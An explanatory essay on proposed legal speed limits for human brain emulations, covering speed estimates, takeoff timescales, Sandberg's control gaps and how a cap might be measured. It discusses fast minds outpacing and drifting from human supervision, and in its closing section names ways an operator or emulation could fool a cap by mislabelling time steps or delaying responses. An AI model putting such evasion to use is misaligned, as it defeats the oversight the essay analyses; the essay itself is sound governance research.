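# Legal speed limits on human brain emulations during a transition period

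## What a human emulation is and how fast it could run

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce the brain's behavior by simulating the processes that cause it. An emulation of a person's brain should remember, reason and decide as that person would. Nobody has built an emulation of a human or any other mammal.

A human emulation is a program, so its speed depends on its hardware rather than on brain chemistry. On fast enough machines, an emulation might live through a year while the people around it lived through a week. One suggested safety policy is a law that would hold emulations at or near human speed during a transition period, meaning the years between the first working human emulations and the point at which institutions can govern faster ones. How much this law would slow emulations depends on how fast they could run without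 it, and estimates range from about five to more than a million times human speed.

### From a brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory, or report that it had none.

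The first step in making an emulation is to scan a brain. Technicians fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The process destroys the brain, and for a human it would produce at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of images. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, but very little of its chemistry, which helps determine how strongly it acts. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can resolve synapses with molecular labels still in place.

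To turn a static brain scan into a running emulation, researchers need a functional model, meaning rules for how a neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. The useful rule that needs the least computation treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with incoming current and fires at a threshold. It takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. Hodgkin–Huxley models, which follow the ion channels in the cell membrane, take from a few hundred to well over a thousand, and some models split each neuron into several linked compartments with their own channels. Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the range that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave for the human brain in a 2008 roadmap, 10^15 to 10^30 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

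Long-term learning is even harder to model. The two worked scenarios in the 2025 report leave it out, so an emulation built to either one could not form new memories. Running such an emulation fast would be of little use, because it would retain nothing from even a century of subjective time.

The simulation advances the whole brain in small steps, usually 0.1 milliseconds of brain time each. At every step the computer updates the neurons, works out which have fired and passes those signals on. Ten thousand steps make one second of subjective time, the time the emulation lives through. The speed factor is subjective time divided by calendar time. A computer that completes the ten thousand steps in one second runs the emulation at 1×, or real time. If it needs half a second, the speed factor is 2×, and if it needs a minute, the speed factor is 1/60×.

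In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. A sped-up emulation is the clearest example of the first form, and a cap on speed addresses that case directly.

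### Hanson's top cheap speed

The economist Robin Hanson made the case for very fast emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about the society they might form. His chapter *Scales* starts with the brain's parallelism: billions of slow neurons work at once. A builder can therefore double an emulation's speed by putting half as many neurons on each processor and buying twice as many processors. Cost rises in proportion to speed, so an hour of subjective time costs about the same whether the emulation runs quickly or slowly. This holds until some part of the work cannot be divided any further. The "top cheap" speed is Hanson's term for the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional.

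Hanson considers two limits on an emulation's speed, signal delay and computation. Signals travel along human nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and along circuit boards at about half the speed of light. If signal delay were the limit, an emulated brain the size of a real one could run between one million and 300 million times faster than the original. For computation, a real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. A parallel program that needed 10,000 of those cycles to compute one firing would take 15 billionths of a second, about 1.3 million times faster than the neuron. Since quite complex parallel programs fit in 10,000 cycles, Hanson concludes that a speedup of a million looks feasible.

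He adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. The figure of 10,000 cycles is also an assumption, since nobody has written the program.

### An estimate from present-day chips

The low figure comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post estimates how many Nvidia H100s, data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, would be needed to run the more detailed of the two scenarios in the State of Brain Emulation Report. That scenario uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that strengthen or weaken over short periods.

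A naive program needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s to emulate a human brain in real time, and 98 per cent of that goes on synapses. Nearly all of it is wasted, because a neuron in the cortex fires perhaps one to five times a second, while the program updates each of its synapses ten thousand times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives there, and calculates in one step how the synapse has changed since the last signal. Memory then becomes the constraint. The state of 170 trillion synapses has to stay in fast memory whether or not the program is using it, and with the extra data needed for long-term learning it comes to about 3.5 petabytes, enough to fill some 40,000 H100s. The post's central estimate is 20,000 H100s, which assumes deleting the weakest synapses, and its low estimate is 10,000, which assumes deleting more. The author acknowledges that nobody has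 validated such pruning in a biophysical brain simulation.

The time step limits how fast an emulation can run, because every chip must finish its share of a step and exchange signals with the others before the next step begins. With 20,000 chips, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds to advance them by one step.

| Speed factor | Time available per step | Left after the neuron calculations |
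|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 µs | 89 µs |
| 5× | 20 µs | 9 µs |
| 10× | 10 µs | none (1 µs short) |
| 100× | 1 µs | none |

The time left in each step after simulating the neurons has to cover the synapses and all the traffic between chips. At 5× there is some room. At 10× the neurons alone take longer than the step allows, and at 100× the whole step lasts about as long as one round trip across the network. The author concludes that emulations could plausibly reach about 5×.

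The 5× ceiling depends partly on money, though. Doubling the fleet to 40,000 chips halves the neurons on each one and cuts the time spent computing them to under 6 microseconds per step, which would allow about 17× if arithmetic were the only limit. This is the proportional cost Hanson describes, and a rich enough operator could keep adding chips until the messages between them took up the whole step. The requirement that all chips synchronise at every step may also be too strict. By Hanson's figures, the fastest nerve fibres take about 0.8 milliseconds, or eight steps, to carry a signal ten centimetres, so chips that hold distant parts of the brain could exchange signals less often, though chips that hold neighbouring tissue would still have to synchronise at every step.

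The largest run so far slowed down as its neurons sent more signals. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that uses magnetic resonance images to build networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The model has 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and it ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), from the same group, reports that simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 firings and 118.8 seconds at 30. The model therefore ran at between 1/119 and 1/65 of real time, and the forum post quotes only the slowest figure. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, attributes the slowdown to the links between the processors. Reaching 5× real time would take a speedup of 300 to 600 times, while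 also simulating far more detailed neurons.

### How far to trust the low figure

The post's author wrote it with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and describes the appendices, which contain most of the calculations behind the chip counts, as mostly the model's work. The numbers should therefore be checked against an outside source, and the State of Brain Emulation Report, which the post uses for its inputs, can serve as one.

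The post's chip count holds up. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on the model. If a human neuron needs the same, 86 billion of them need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or the memory of about 16,000 to 32,000 H100s. That is within the post's range without any pruning, but it doesn't include long-term learning. Zanichelli and colleagues also agree that memory and the links between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing does. The post assumes that event-driven programs give a saving of about 25-fold overall, which is more cautious than their estimate of several orders of magnitude.

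The 5× ceiling is less certain. In their hardware chapter, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest only that real-time emulation of a human brain "may be feasible in the not-too-distant future" on large clusters. The 5× figure is the post's own, and its appendix seems to count the saving from half precision twice. With learning included, the starting requirement is 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which the event-driven method cuts to about 1.2 × 10^18. An H100 performs about 130 trillion half-precision operations a second outside its specialised matrix units, which brain simulation cannot use, so real time should take about 9,000 chips. The appendix gives about 5,000, apparently because it halves the work for half precision and then also divides by the half-precision speed. The fleet would still have 20,000 chips, because memory determines its size, but it could run at only a little over 2× real time.

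The post also makes a smaller error. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, but the post describes the scan as already done. These errors don't overturn the general conclusion that, with detailed neuron models and chips like the H100, a human emulation at a sensible price would run at between one and five times human speed.

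Slowing an emulation down saves less when memory makes up more of its cost. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) reports Hanson's reasoning that an emulation at twice the speed needs about twice the computing hardware but the same memory, so running slower saves money until memory becomes the main cost. He put that point at around a ten-billionth of human speed, based partly on the price of hard disks. But an emulation running at human speed cannot keep its state on a hard disk. If its state fills the fast memory of 20,000 chips, as in the forum post, that point is slightly above human speed. An operator who kept such an emulation at exactly 1× would own chips that stood idle about half the time, and could double its speed without buying anything.

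### Why the two answers differ

Most of the gap between the 5× and million-fold estimates comes from the hardware they assume. Hanson's figure of 1.5 trillionths of a second is for the fastest circuits known when he wrote. A commercial processor takes about half a billionth of a second per cycle, some 300 times longer, and at that rate his 10,000 cycles give a speedup of about 4,000×. He also assumes that every neuron has its own circuits, while an H100 shares its circuits among millions of neurons.

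Hardware closer to Hanson's picture exists on a small scale in neuromorphic chips, which have neuron-like units built directly into the silicon. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion of these neurons and 128 billion synapses, about a seventy-fifth of the neurons in a human brain and less than a thousandth of the synapses. The BrainScaleS-2 chip from Heidelberg University runs about a thousand times faster than biology because its analogue circuits behave like neurons but settle much more quickly than living cells. Each chip has only 512 neurons, so emulating a human brain would take about 170 million chips. They would have to exchange signals a thousand times faster than a brain does, so the communication problem that holds back the graphics processors would be worse.

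The detail of the neuron model explains less of the gap than one might expect. At the post's rate, a five-compartment neuron requires about 69,000 operations in the 20 milliseconds that Hanson allows for a reaction. A parallel program can perform several operations per cycle, so his 10,000 cycles are not absurd for the neuron itself. He does not count the computation for the roughly 2,000 synapses that each neuron has on average, or for the traffic between them. If a faithful emulation needed hundreds of compartments per neuron, or chemistry that neither author includes, both speed estimates would fall.

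Distillation could raise the speeds again. Engineers would train a smaller neural network to copy the behaviour of all or part of the emulation, then run the copy. The forum post cites a central estimate by Joseph Carlsmith (2020) that 10^15 FLOP/s might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. Eight H100s supply that at half precision, so a fleet of 20,000 would run a single mind at well over 2,000×, counting arithmetic alone. It is unknown whether distillation can reduce the computation that far. According to the post, it would probably work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but it is doubtful for months or years of thought and memory. A distilled copy might also fail the definition given earlier, since it would match the outputs without the same inner workings.

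Hardware progress will not raise every limit on emulation speed at the same rate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the bandwidth of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. At those rates, processing speed grows tenfold in a little over four years, and bandwidth in nearly fourteen. If bandwidth is the limit, emulations that could first run at 5× in a given year would not reach 50× for more than a decade, unless somebody designed machines for the purpose.

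### Where emulation stands, and when a human one might come

As of late 2026, the most complete models are of very small animals, and none is biologically accurate. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986. BAAIWorm, the most advanced simulation of the worm, links its nervous system to a virtual body and reproduces basic locomotion. The simulated synapses do not change, so BAAIWorm cannot learn, and it does not model any particular worm. For the fruit fly, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the wiring diagram to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons, which correctly predicted the circuits behind feeding and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no fly simulation yet keeps the whole brain active at its natural resting level.

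A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre, some 0.2 per cent of the whole. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. Simulations already cover much more of the brain. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a model of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A team that included the Allen Institute ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told the trade magazine GEN that the long-term goal is whole-brain models, "eventually even human models". With no complete mouse connectome, such models must assume much of the wiring, so they simulate a typical mouse rather than a particular one. For the human brain, researchers have imaged about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth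 of the total, and had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of its neurons by the time of the 2025 report.

Forecasts are later for larger brains. The summary of findings published with the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) suggests that emulating brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies, small fish and bees, could be possible this decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. Schons expects that recording the activity of a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever, so researchers hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human brain simulation as "likely a few decades away".

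Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) simulates 100,000 scenarios with randomly varied assumptions about computing power, budgets, scanning and neuroscience. Of the scenarios in which emulation arrives, half have it by 2064 and only 2.4 per cent before 2040. Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely his own guesses.

The forum post argues that a human emulation will come after AI that matches people in general. The field has fewer than 500 dedicated researchers and has not finished validating an emulation of even a worm. Very capable AI would speed up the software and the experimental design, but somebody would still have to grow neurons, slice tissue, test the method on a mouse and then scan a person, largely in that order. The post estimates that this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, but considers more than a year likelier.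 *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a similar expectation among 67 experts, 89 per cent of whom thought digital minds unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence. However, the survey is only indirect evidence about emulations, because it defined "digital minds" as any computers with subjective experience, and the respondents expected the first to be machine-learning systems. Some respondents may also have answered as they did more because they expect general AI soon than because they think it must come first.

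The speed of the first emulations depends partly on which of the required technologies arrives last. In Sandberg's model, hardware arrives last in 56 per cent of scenarios, and the first emulation then strains the biggest computer its makers can afford. Neuroscience arrives last in 35 per cent, and by then computing may be so cheap that the same budget would run many emulations at once, or a few very fast ones, with their speed limited by the links between chips. If AI companies build their data centres first and AI then supplies the missing neuroscience, as predicted in the forum post, the first human emulations would be closer to the case where neuroscience arrives last.

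## Why starting at human level is thought safer, and what speed does to that

Some people who worry about superintelligent machines see brain emulation as a safer route to them than de novo AI, meaning AI built or trained without copying a brain. They argue that emulations inherit human motives, that people know in advance what emulations can do, and that emulations begin at human level, so institutions have time to react. A speed cap would mainly protect the third premise, because an emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than a person leaves institutions very little time to react, even if its thoughts are ordinary.

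### The three premises and Bostrom's doubts

Bostrom (2014) gives the main discussion of the argument in *Superintelligence*, where he asks whether anyone concerned about the risks should promote emulation research. The notes of an online reading group, *Superintelligence 27*, summarise his doubts about each premise.

An emulation that copies a person faithfully should want what the person wanted, whereas the makers of an AI built from scratch must choose its goals and may get them wrong. A contributor to a 2011 mailing-list thread, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, called human motivation messy and unreliable but "a fairly known factor". Bostrom doubts that human nature is a good template. He also suspects that an emulation could be useful as a worker before it was accurate enough to keep the person's motives. According to the summary of his views in *Superintelligence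 Reading Group 3*, a crude copy might manage some human tasks and be alien in other ways. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that even accurately copied motives might not last in a digital environment so unlike the one the person knew.

The premise about abilities rests on long experience with people. Teachers, employers and psychologists know roughly how fast people learn and how they go wrong, and an emulated engineer should do about as well as the original engineer did. This experience covers only unaltered emulations, though. An operator could add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex, or make its neurons more excitable, far more easily than in a living brain, and the result would have no human precedent. Bostrom also points out that designers can build a de novo AI to be easy to understand.

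The third premise is that emulations would lead to a slower takeoff than de novo AI. Bostrom defines the takeoff as starting when a machine matches a typical adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014, and ending when its abilities vastly exceed those of all present humanity combined. Emulations might take longer to cover this distance because they might use computing power less efficiently, which would leave less spare hardware to exploit at the start. They might also be no cleverer than people, only faster and more numerous. Bostrom does not find it clear that the takeoff would be slower, and the second reason has a large exception, since greater speed and numbers would both let emulations get more done. He thinks a slow takeoff would give people a better chance of keeping control, but would also make it more likely that several rival powers emerge,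 which he considers worse than one.

80,000 Hours claims a different timing benefit, advance warning. Researchers will very probably emulate a simple worm before a person, so governments should see human emulation coming. But that warning would come before the first human emulation, while the third premise is about the time available afterwards. Human emulation could also arrive abruptly. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that most technologies improve gradually, but emulation takes over a finished design. The commenter compares this to picking the lock on another civilisation's store of advanced technology, where years of improving the lockpicks yield nothing until the door opens.

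Bostrom argues that someone could accept all three premises and still have reason not to promote emulation. Brain scanning could teach engineers enough neuroscience to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a person. He considers this kind of AI more dangerous than others. If emulations came first, people would also have to get through a second transition when someone built a stronger de novo AI. He thinks emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but he is unsure whether it would lower the total risk. If general AI arrives before emulations, as the LessWrong forum post predicts, emulations will come too late to make that transition safer by starting at human level.

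### Two meanings of human level

"Human level" can describe the quality of an emulation's thought, meaning which problems it can solve given enough time, or the amount of thinking it does in a calendar year. The difference rarely matters among biological people, because they all think at about the same speed. An emulation of an ordinary engineer running at 1,000× human speed thinks as well as the engineer but does a thousand times as much thinking per year. In Bostrom's terms it is a speed superintelligence from its first day, even though the engineer could have had all the same ideas given enough time.

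The third premise requires human level in both speed and quality, because institutions have time to react only if they can follow the system's ideas and it cannot fit lifetimes of thinking between two of their decisions. If an agency takes a year to investigate an emulation of human quality running at 1,000×, the emulation has a thousand subjective years to prepare its defence. A machine that thinks at human speed but with far higher quality raises a different problem. Bostrom suspects that some problems are beyond any number of unenhanced people working together, so officials might study such a machine's plan for years and still not see its purpose.

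Copying also raises the amount of thought. A blog post, Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, warns that speed and copying together could turn one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers that humanity would be unlikely to keep up with. A thousand copies at 1× complete a thousand years of thought in a calendar year, as does one emulation at 1,000×. A speed cap would not prevent this, but each copy would have had only a year to follow its own line of thought. Bostrom expects fast minds to do best at long tasks whose steps must be done in order, and large groups of minds to do best at work that divides into parts. A cap therefore limits how far any single line of reasoning can run between official checks.

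### The arithmetic of subjective time

Multiplying by the speed factor converts the periods that institutions work in.

| Calendar period | Subjective time at 5× | Subjective time at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| One night (8 hours) | 40 hours | 11 months |
| One weekend | 10 days | 5.5 years |
| 90-day public consultation | about 15 months | about 247 years |
| One year | 5 years | 1,000 years |
| Four-year term of office | 20 years | 4,000 years |

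In a public consultation, an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before making it final. If the consultation lasts 90 days, an emulation subject to the rule and running at 5× human speed has about 15 subjective months to study the draft, find its loopholes and prepare for it. At 1,000× it has about 247 years, and at any speed above about 160× it has longer than a forty-year career. To limit the emulation to 90 subjective days, the agency would have to close the consultation after 18 days at 5×, and after a little over two hours at 1,000×. Officials might manage 18 days with difficulty, but two hours is too short for a public consultation.

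A thousand years of thought would produce less than a thousand years of progress, because some work has to wait for the physical world. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg reviews the limits on fast computing. Signals travel at close to the speed of light, large machines respond slowly, and a fast controller often has to wait for information. He also discusses Amdahl's law, the rule that extra processors can speed up a task only so much because some steps must run in sequence. The same reasoning applies to a project that depends on experiments, construction or replies from ordinary people. If such waiting makes up a tenth of the project at human speed, an emulation at 5× finishes it 3.6 times sooner, and one at 1,000× finishes it 9.9 times sooner. If waiting makes up a hundredth, they finish it 4.8 and 91 times sooner.

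The table therefore exaggerates what a fast emulation could do in medicine or manufacturing, which involve long waits. It is more accurate for writing software, planning, trading or looking for legal loopholes, and overseers would have the most trouble keeping up with emulations there.

### What people can still do during a takeoff

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how much calendar time they take. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Sandberg explains the difference by what people can still do. In a slow takeoff, society has ample time for considered action. A legislature can pass a law, see it fail and amend it, and governments can negotiate a treaty. In a moderate takeoff, there may be no time for deep deliberation, but people can still act, especially if they have "cached" actions. These are plans made beforehand that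 can be started quickly, such as using an emergency power already in statute. In a fast takeoff, events move faster than people can make decisions, so only measures already running matter.

These categories use calendar time, so the same work can fall into any of them depending on how fast the emulations run. If getting from the first emulations to strong superintelligence required a team of emulations to do a hundred years of pure thought, it would take a century at 1× and twenty years at 5×, both slow takeoffs. At 100× it would take one year, a moderate takeoff. At 1,000× it would take about five weeks, on the border between moderate and fast, and at Hanson's million-fold speed it would take less than an hour. The emulations would be equally intelligent in every case. But if a tenth of the work had to wait for the physical world, it would take at least ten years at any speed, and the takeoff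 could not be fast.

How much a cap matters to the whole takeoff therefore depends heavily on how much of the work is pure thought, which nobody knows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that AI will make change too fast for extended deliberation and slow trial and error. That forecast concerns AI in general, but institutions would face the same difficulty with fast emulations.

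### Sandberg's two gaps

Sandberg calls the difference in speed between a process and its controller a cybernetic gap. Control does not always weaken gradually as the gap widens, and he notes that a regulator that can no longer keep up can suddenly become worse than useless. A helmsman who reacts a little late makes the boat sway, and with a longer delay he may lose the course altogether. Sandberg's historical example is an empire, which cannot hold a province if rebels can raise an army before its own arrives. If an agency needs 60 days to get from a first report to enforcement, an emulation running at 5× human speed experiences ten months in which to prepare, and one at 1,000× experiences 164 years.

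Sandberg uses "ethical gap" to mean a difference in speed between computation and human life that makes it hard for people to set goals for a fast system. An emulation that runs at 1,000× and receives an instruction one morning will have worked on it for more than two and a half years by the next morning. It will probably have made many choices that its employer did not foresee and would have wanted to discuss. Asking would delay the work, since an hour's wait for a reply is about six weeks of the emulation's time. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other and limit contact with people. Emulations could therefore drift away from human supervision without anyone intending it.

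Speed also weakens the premises about motives and abilities. Sandberg argues that people and organisations have a "change budget", an amount of change they can absorb without becoming something else, and that the amount matters more than the time it takes. What people know about human character comes from lives of a century at most, so nobody has any evidence of what a human mind would want or be able to do after living longer. An emulation running at 5× would take two decades to live through another hundred years, which would leave time to notice if its character changed, while one running at 1,000× would take about five weeks.

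One response is to speed up the controllers too, since the gap stays the same if both sides speed up equally. Sandberg thinks this can work for routine, well-defined decisions. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, automatic rules that halt trading when prices or volumes move too far. But a circuit breaker reacts only to what it measures. If the measure is poor, the breaker can raise false alarms, or miss the danger and leave everyone feeling safe. Sandberg also fears that officials would come to favour the parts of government that computers can run over slower work that needs judgement. Automatic rules could therefore help with dangers described in advance, but the third premise is supposed to give people time to deal with the others.

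### From the gaps to a cap

Governments can also slow down whatever they are trying to control. Sandberg thinks it unlikely that anyone could control the growth of computing as a whole, but says governments can certainly mandate speed limits in particular places, such as delays on stock markets to discourage high-frequency trading. His paper deliberately leaves aside minds that run faster than human ones, so applying the idea to emulations is an inference. Officials, courts and voters work in calendar time, and the amount an emulation can think between two of their decisions grows in proportion to its speed. At 1×, each emulation has as much time between decisions as any citizen has now, a situation institutions already know how to handle. A cap near 1× would therefore keep the third premise true of the amount of thought as well as its quality, at least for each individual emulation.

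This reasoning assumes that institutions would use the extra calendar time well. Bostrom distinguishes problems that people solve by experience from problems that they solve by insight. Experience takes calendar time, and governments would have to learn much of what they need to know about emulations this way. A court, for example, cannot rule until somebody brings a case. Bostrom classes controlling a superintelligence as a problem of insight, for which the date matters less than how much good thinking people have done by then. A speed cap helps less with that problem, and it also slows any emulations working on it.

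A longer transition also adds what Bostrom calls "state risk", a danger that builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as the risk of nuclear war. In 2014 he judged that a decade's delay would add very little because the existing level of state risk was low, and his claim applies only when it is low. The risk might not be low in the years after the first human emulation if rival states were competing to run more of them. The case for a speed limit is strongest if those years are fairly calm and institutions mostly need practice.

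### Whether an early cap would do anything

If the first emulations could run no faster than about 5×, as the forum post estimates, a cap might have little effect. A limit of 5× or more would not slow them at all, and a limit of 1× would slow them fivefold at most, or about twofold if the true ceiling is nearer 2×. Oversight would be harder at 5×, but it would not fail as it would at 1,000×. Large companies already spend far more hours on a draft rule than the officials who wrote it, and 15 months is long enough for agencies to plan. On these figures, the first human emulation would not by itself make a cap urgent.

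The speed could rise later, though, and how much warning regulators had would depend on what raised it. If the links between chips set the limit, the climb from 5× to 50× would take more than a decade, which is long enough to debate and pass a law. Better software could raise the speed much faster. An operator who distilled the emulation into a smaller network might pass 2,000× on the same chips, with no purchase or construction for a regulator to notice. If the distilled copy worked, the speed could jump several hundredfold during a 90-day consultation on whether to have a cap. Only a law already in force would help then, which would be a cached action in Sandberg's sense.

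Nobody knows whether distillation would work that well. The objection therefore defeats the claim that the earliest emulations would need slowing down, but leaves a good reason to legislate before they arrive. It also affects where to set the limit, because a limit of about 5× would not slow emulations until a jump came, while a limit of 1× could cut their speed by up to four-fifths from the first day.

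## What a speed cap would measure and forbid

A legislature that wanted to keep emulations near human speed would have to define speed, set a limit, and decide who is responsible when an emulation exceeds it. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for such a law. The closest published proposal limits how much computing an AI system may use per second, and the closest rules in force slow or halt trading on stock exchanges. Neither was designed for emulations, and a limit on computing is a poor substitute for a limit on speed.

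### Existing proposals

Sandberg says that governments can mandate speed limits but gives little detail beyond the example of stock-market delays. He mentions speed limits alongside other powers over timing, such as requiring a system to respond within a set period. He also thinks that controlling algorithms is less about banning practices than about watching what happens and adjusting incentives. On that view, a cap should be a number that officials can revise as they learn.

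The most specific figures come from *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre against building superintelligence. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he asks countries that host AI systems to impose two hard limits. The first caps the total computation that goes into any output of an AI model, initially at 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP). The second caps the compute rate, initially at 10^20 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Companies would have to report any model that runs above 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre also says chips could enforce a "speed limit" that stops a model from running faster than an outside authority allows. His proposals are aimed at trained neural networks, and it is unclear whether they would cover an emulation, which copies a network instead of training one.

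In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected that frightened voters might ban emulation, which he calls uploading, or restrict copying. He preferred accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them. He foresaw uploads running at many different speeds but did not discuss a speed limit. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. The closest it comes to a speed cap is the idea of weighting each emulation's vote by its speed, which Hanson thinks is feasible only with intrusive monitoring. Officials would need the same information to enforce a cap.

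Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, come closer to justifying a cap. They tentatively suggest that freedom of thought and some other rights would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign-finance laws may restrict the free speech of billionaires. They also say that society may need extra protections, such as rules on creating AIs, until law enforcement can defend against dangerous ones. A speed cap would suit both ideas, but they do not propose one there, and they count a great increase in mental speed among the benefits that uploaded people might enjoy.

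### Brain time or calculations

A cap could limit the speed factor, by counting simulated brain time, or it could limit the compute rate. Outsiders can check the compute rate more easily, because they can count calculations without understanding the program. But converting the compute rate into a speed requires knowing how many calculations the emulation needs for one second of its own time, and estimates of that number differ enormously. The table applies Aguirre's two limits to four of these estimates.

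| FLOP/s needed for real time | Speed allowed by 10^20 FLOP/s | Subjective time allowed by 10^27 FLOP in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^19 (naive program) | 7× | 2.3 years |
| 10^18 (event-driven program) | 100× | 32 years |
| 3 × 10^17 (event-driven, optimistic) | 330× | 106 years |
| 10^15 (distilled copy, if one works) | 100,000× | 32,000 years |

The maximum speed, as a multiple of human speed, is the compute limit divided by the compute needed to run the emulation in real time. Under the same limit, a naive program could run at about 7 times human speed, while an event-driven one, which skips idle synapses, could run at 100 times or more. The last row assumes that a distilled network could reproduce a person's thinking with 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the figure Hanson assumed in 1994. If a faithful emulation instead needed 10^30 FLOP/s, the highest figure Zanichelli and colleagues quote,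 it could run at only a ten-billionth of human speed.

A compute limit therefore allows more speed each time somebody improves the software, even on the same machines. Aguirre expects a version of this problem for AI in general. He cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and he concedes that a limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable AI followed the same trend. If emulation software improved at that rate, a limit that allowed 7× would allow 100× about three years later. It might improve faster or slower, since image recognition is a very different task.

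Aguirre's remedy, in the essay's *Appendixes*, is to let an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. Suppose the agency cut the limit to 10^15 FLOP/s to hold distilled copies at human speed. A detailed emulation that needed 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would then run at 1/14,000 of human speed, taking 38 years to experience one day. Any single limit on computing favours the crudest emulation that still does the job. Bostrom suspected that crude copies would lose the original person's motives, so the limit would push operators away from the emulations that are supposed to be safest.

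Some fast emulations would use too little computing power to come to the regulator's attention. A distilled copy that needed 10^15 FLOP/s to run in real time could run at just under 1,000× without reaching Aguirre's reporting threshold. Hanson imagined an upload 7 millimetres tall, with a nanomechanical brain that fits inside its head, uses about 16 watts and keeps up with a body that moves 260 times faster than a person's. By his figures it would perform 2.6 × 10^17 instructions a second, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Nobody can build such a machine, but a limit that held the naive program to 7× would allow it.

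An emulation's legal speed would also depend on whether regulators measured the rated speed of the chips or the calculations performed. For a model that runs steadily, Aguirre approximates the compute rate by the total speed of the cluster. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Brain simulation cannot use the chip's matrix units, so it gets only about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. If regulators used rated speed, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 100,000 H100s, which could run an emulation needing 10^18 FLOP/s at about 13× human speed, counting arithmetic alone. If they used calculations performed, the same emulation could legally run at 100×.

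Aguirre's other limit, on total computing, would act more like a maximum age. He counts every calculation that could have changed an output, going back through training and earlier outputs to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. An emulation's memories depend on nearly everything it has computed, so its total would grow for as long as it ran. A naive emulation would reach the 10^27 FLOP limit after 2.3 subjective years at any speed. Conversations with people might restart the count if they qualified as significant changes, but Aguirre devised the definition for trained models, and it doesn't settle whether they would.

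A limit on brain time avoids these difficulties, and it is simple to apply to a detailed simulation because the operator can log the time steps and compare their total with calendar time. But a dishonest operator could label each step as half its true length and report half the true speed. Inspectors could look for this by testing reactions. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and an emulation that did so in a fiftieth of a second would probably be running at about 10×. A slow response would not show that an emulation is running slowly, because it can delay its response on purpose.

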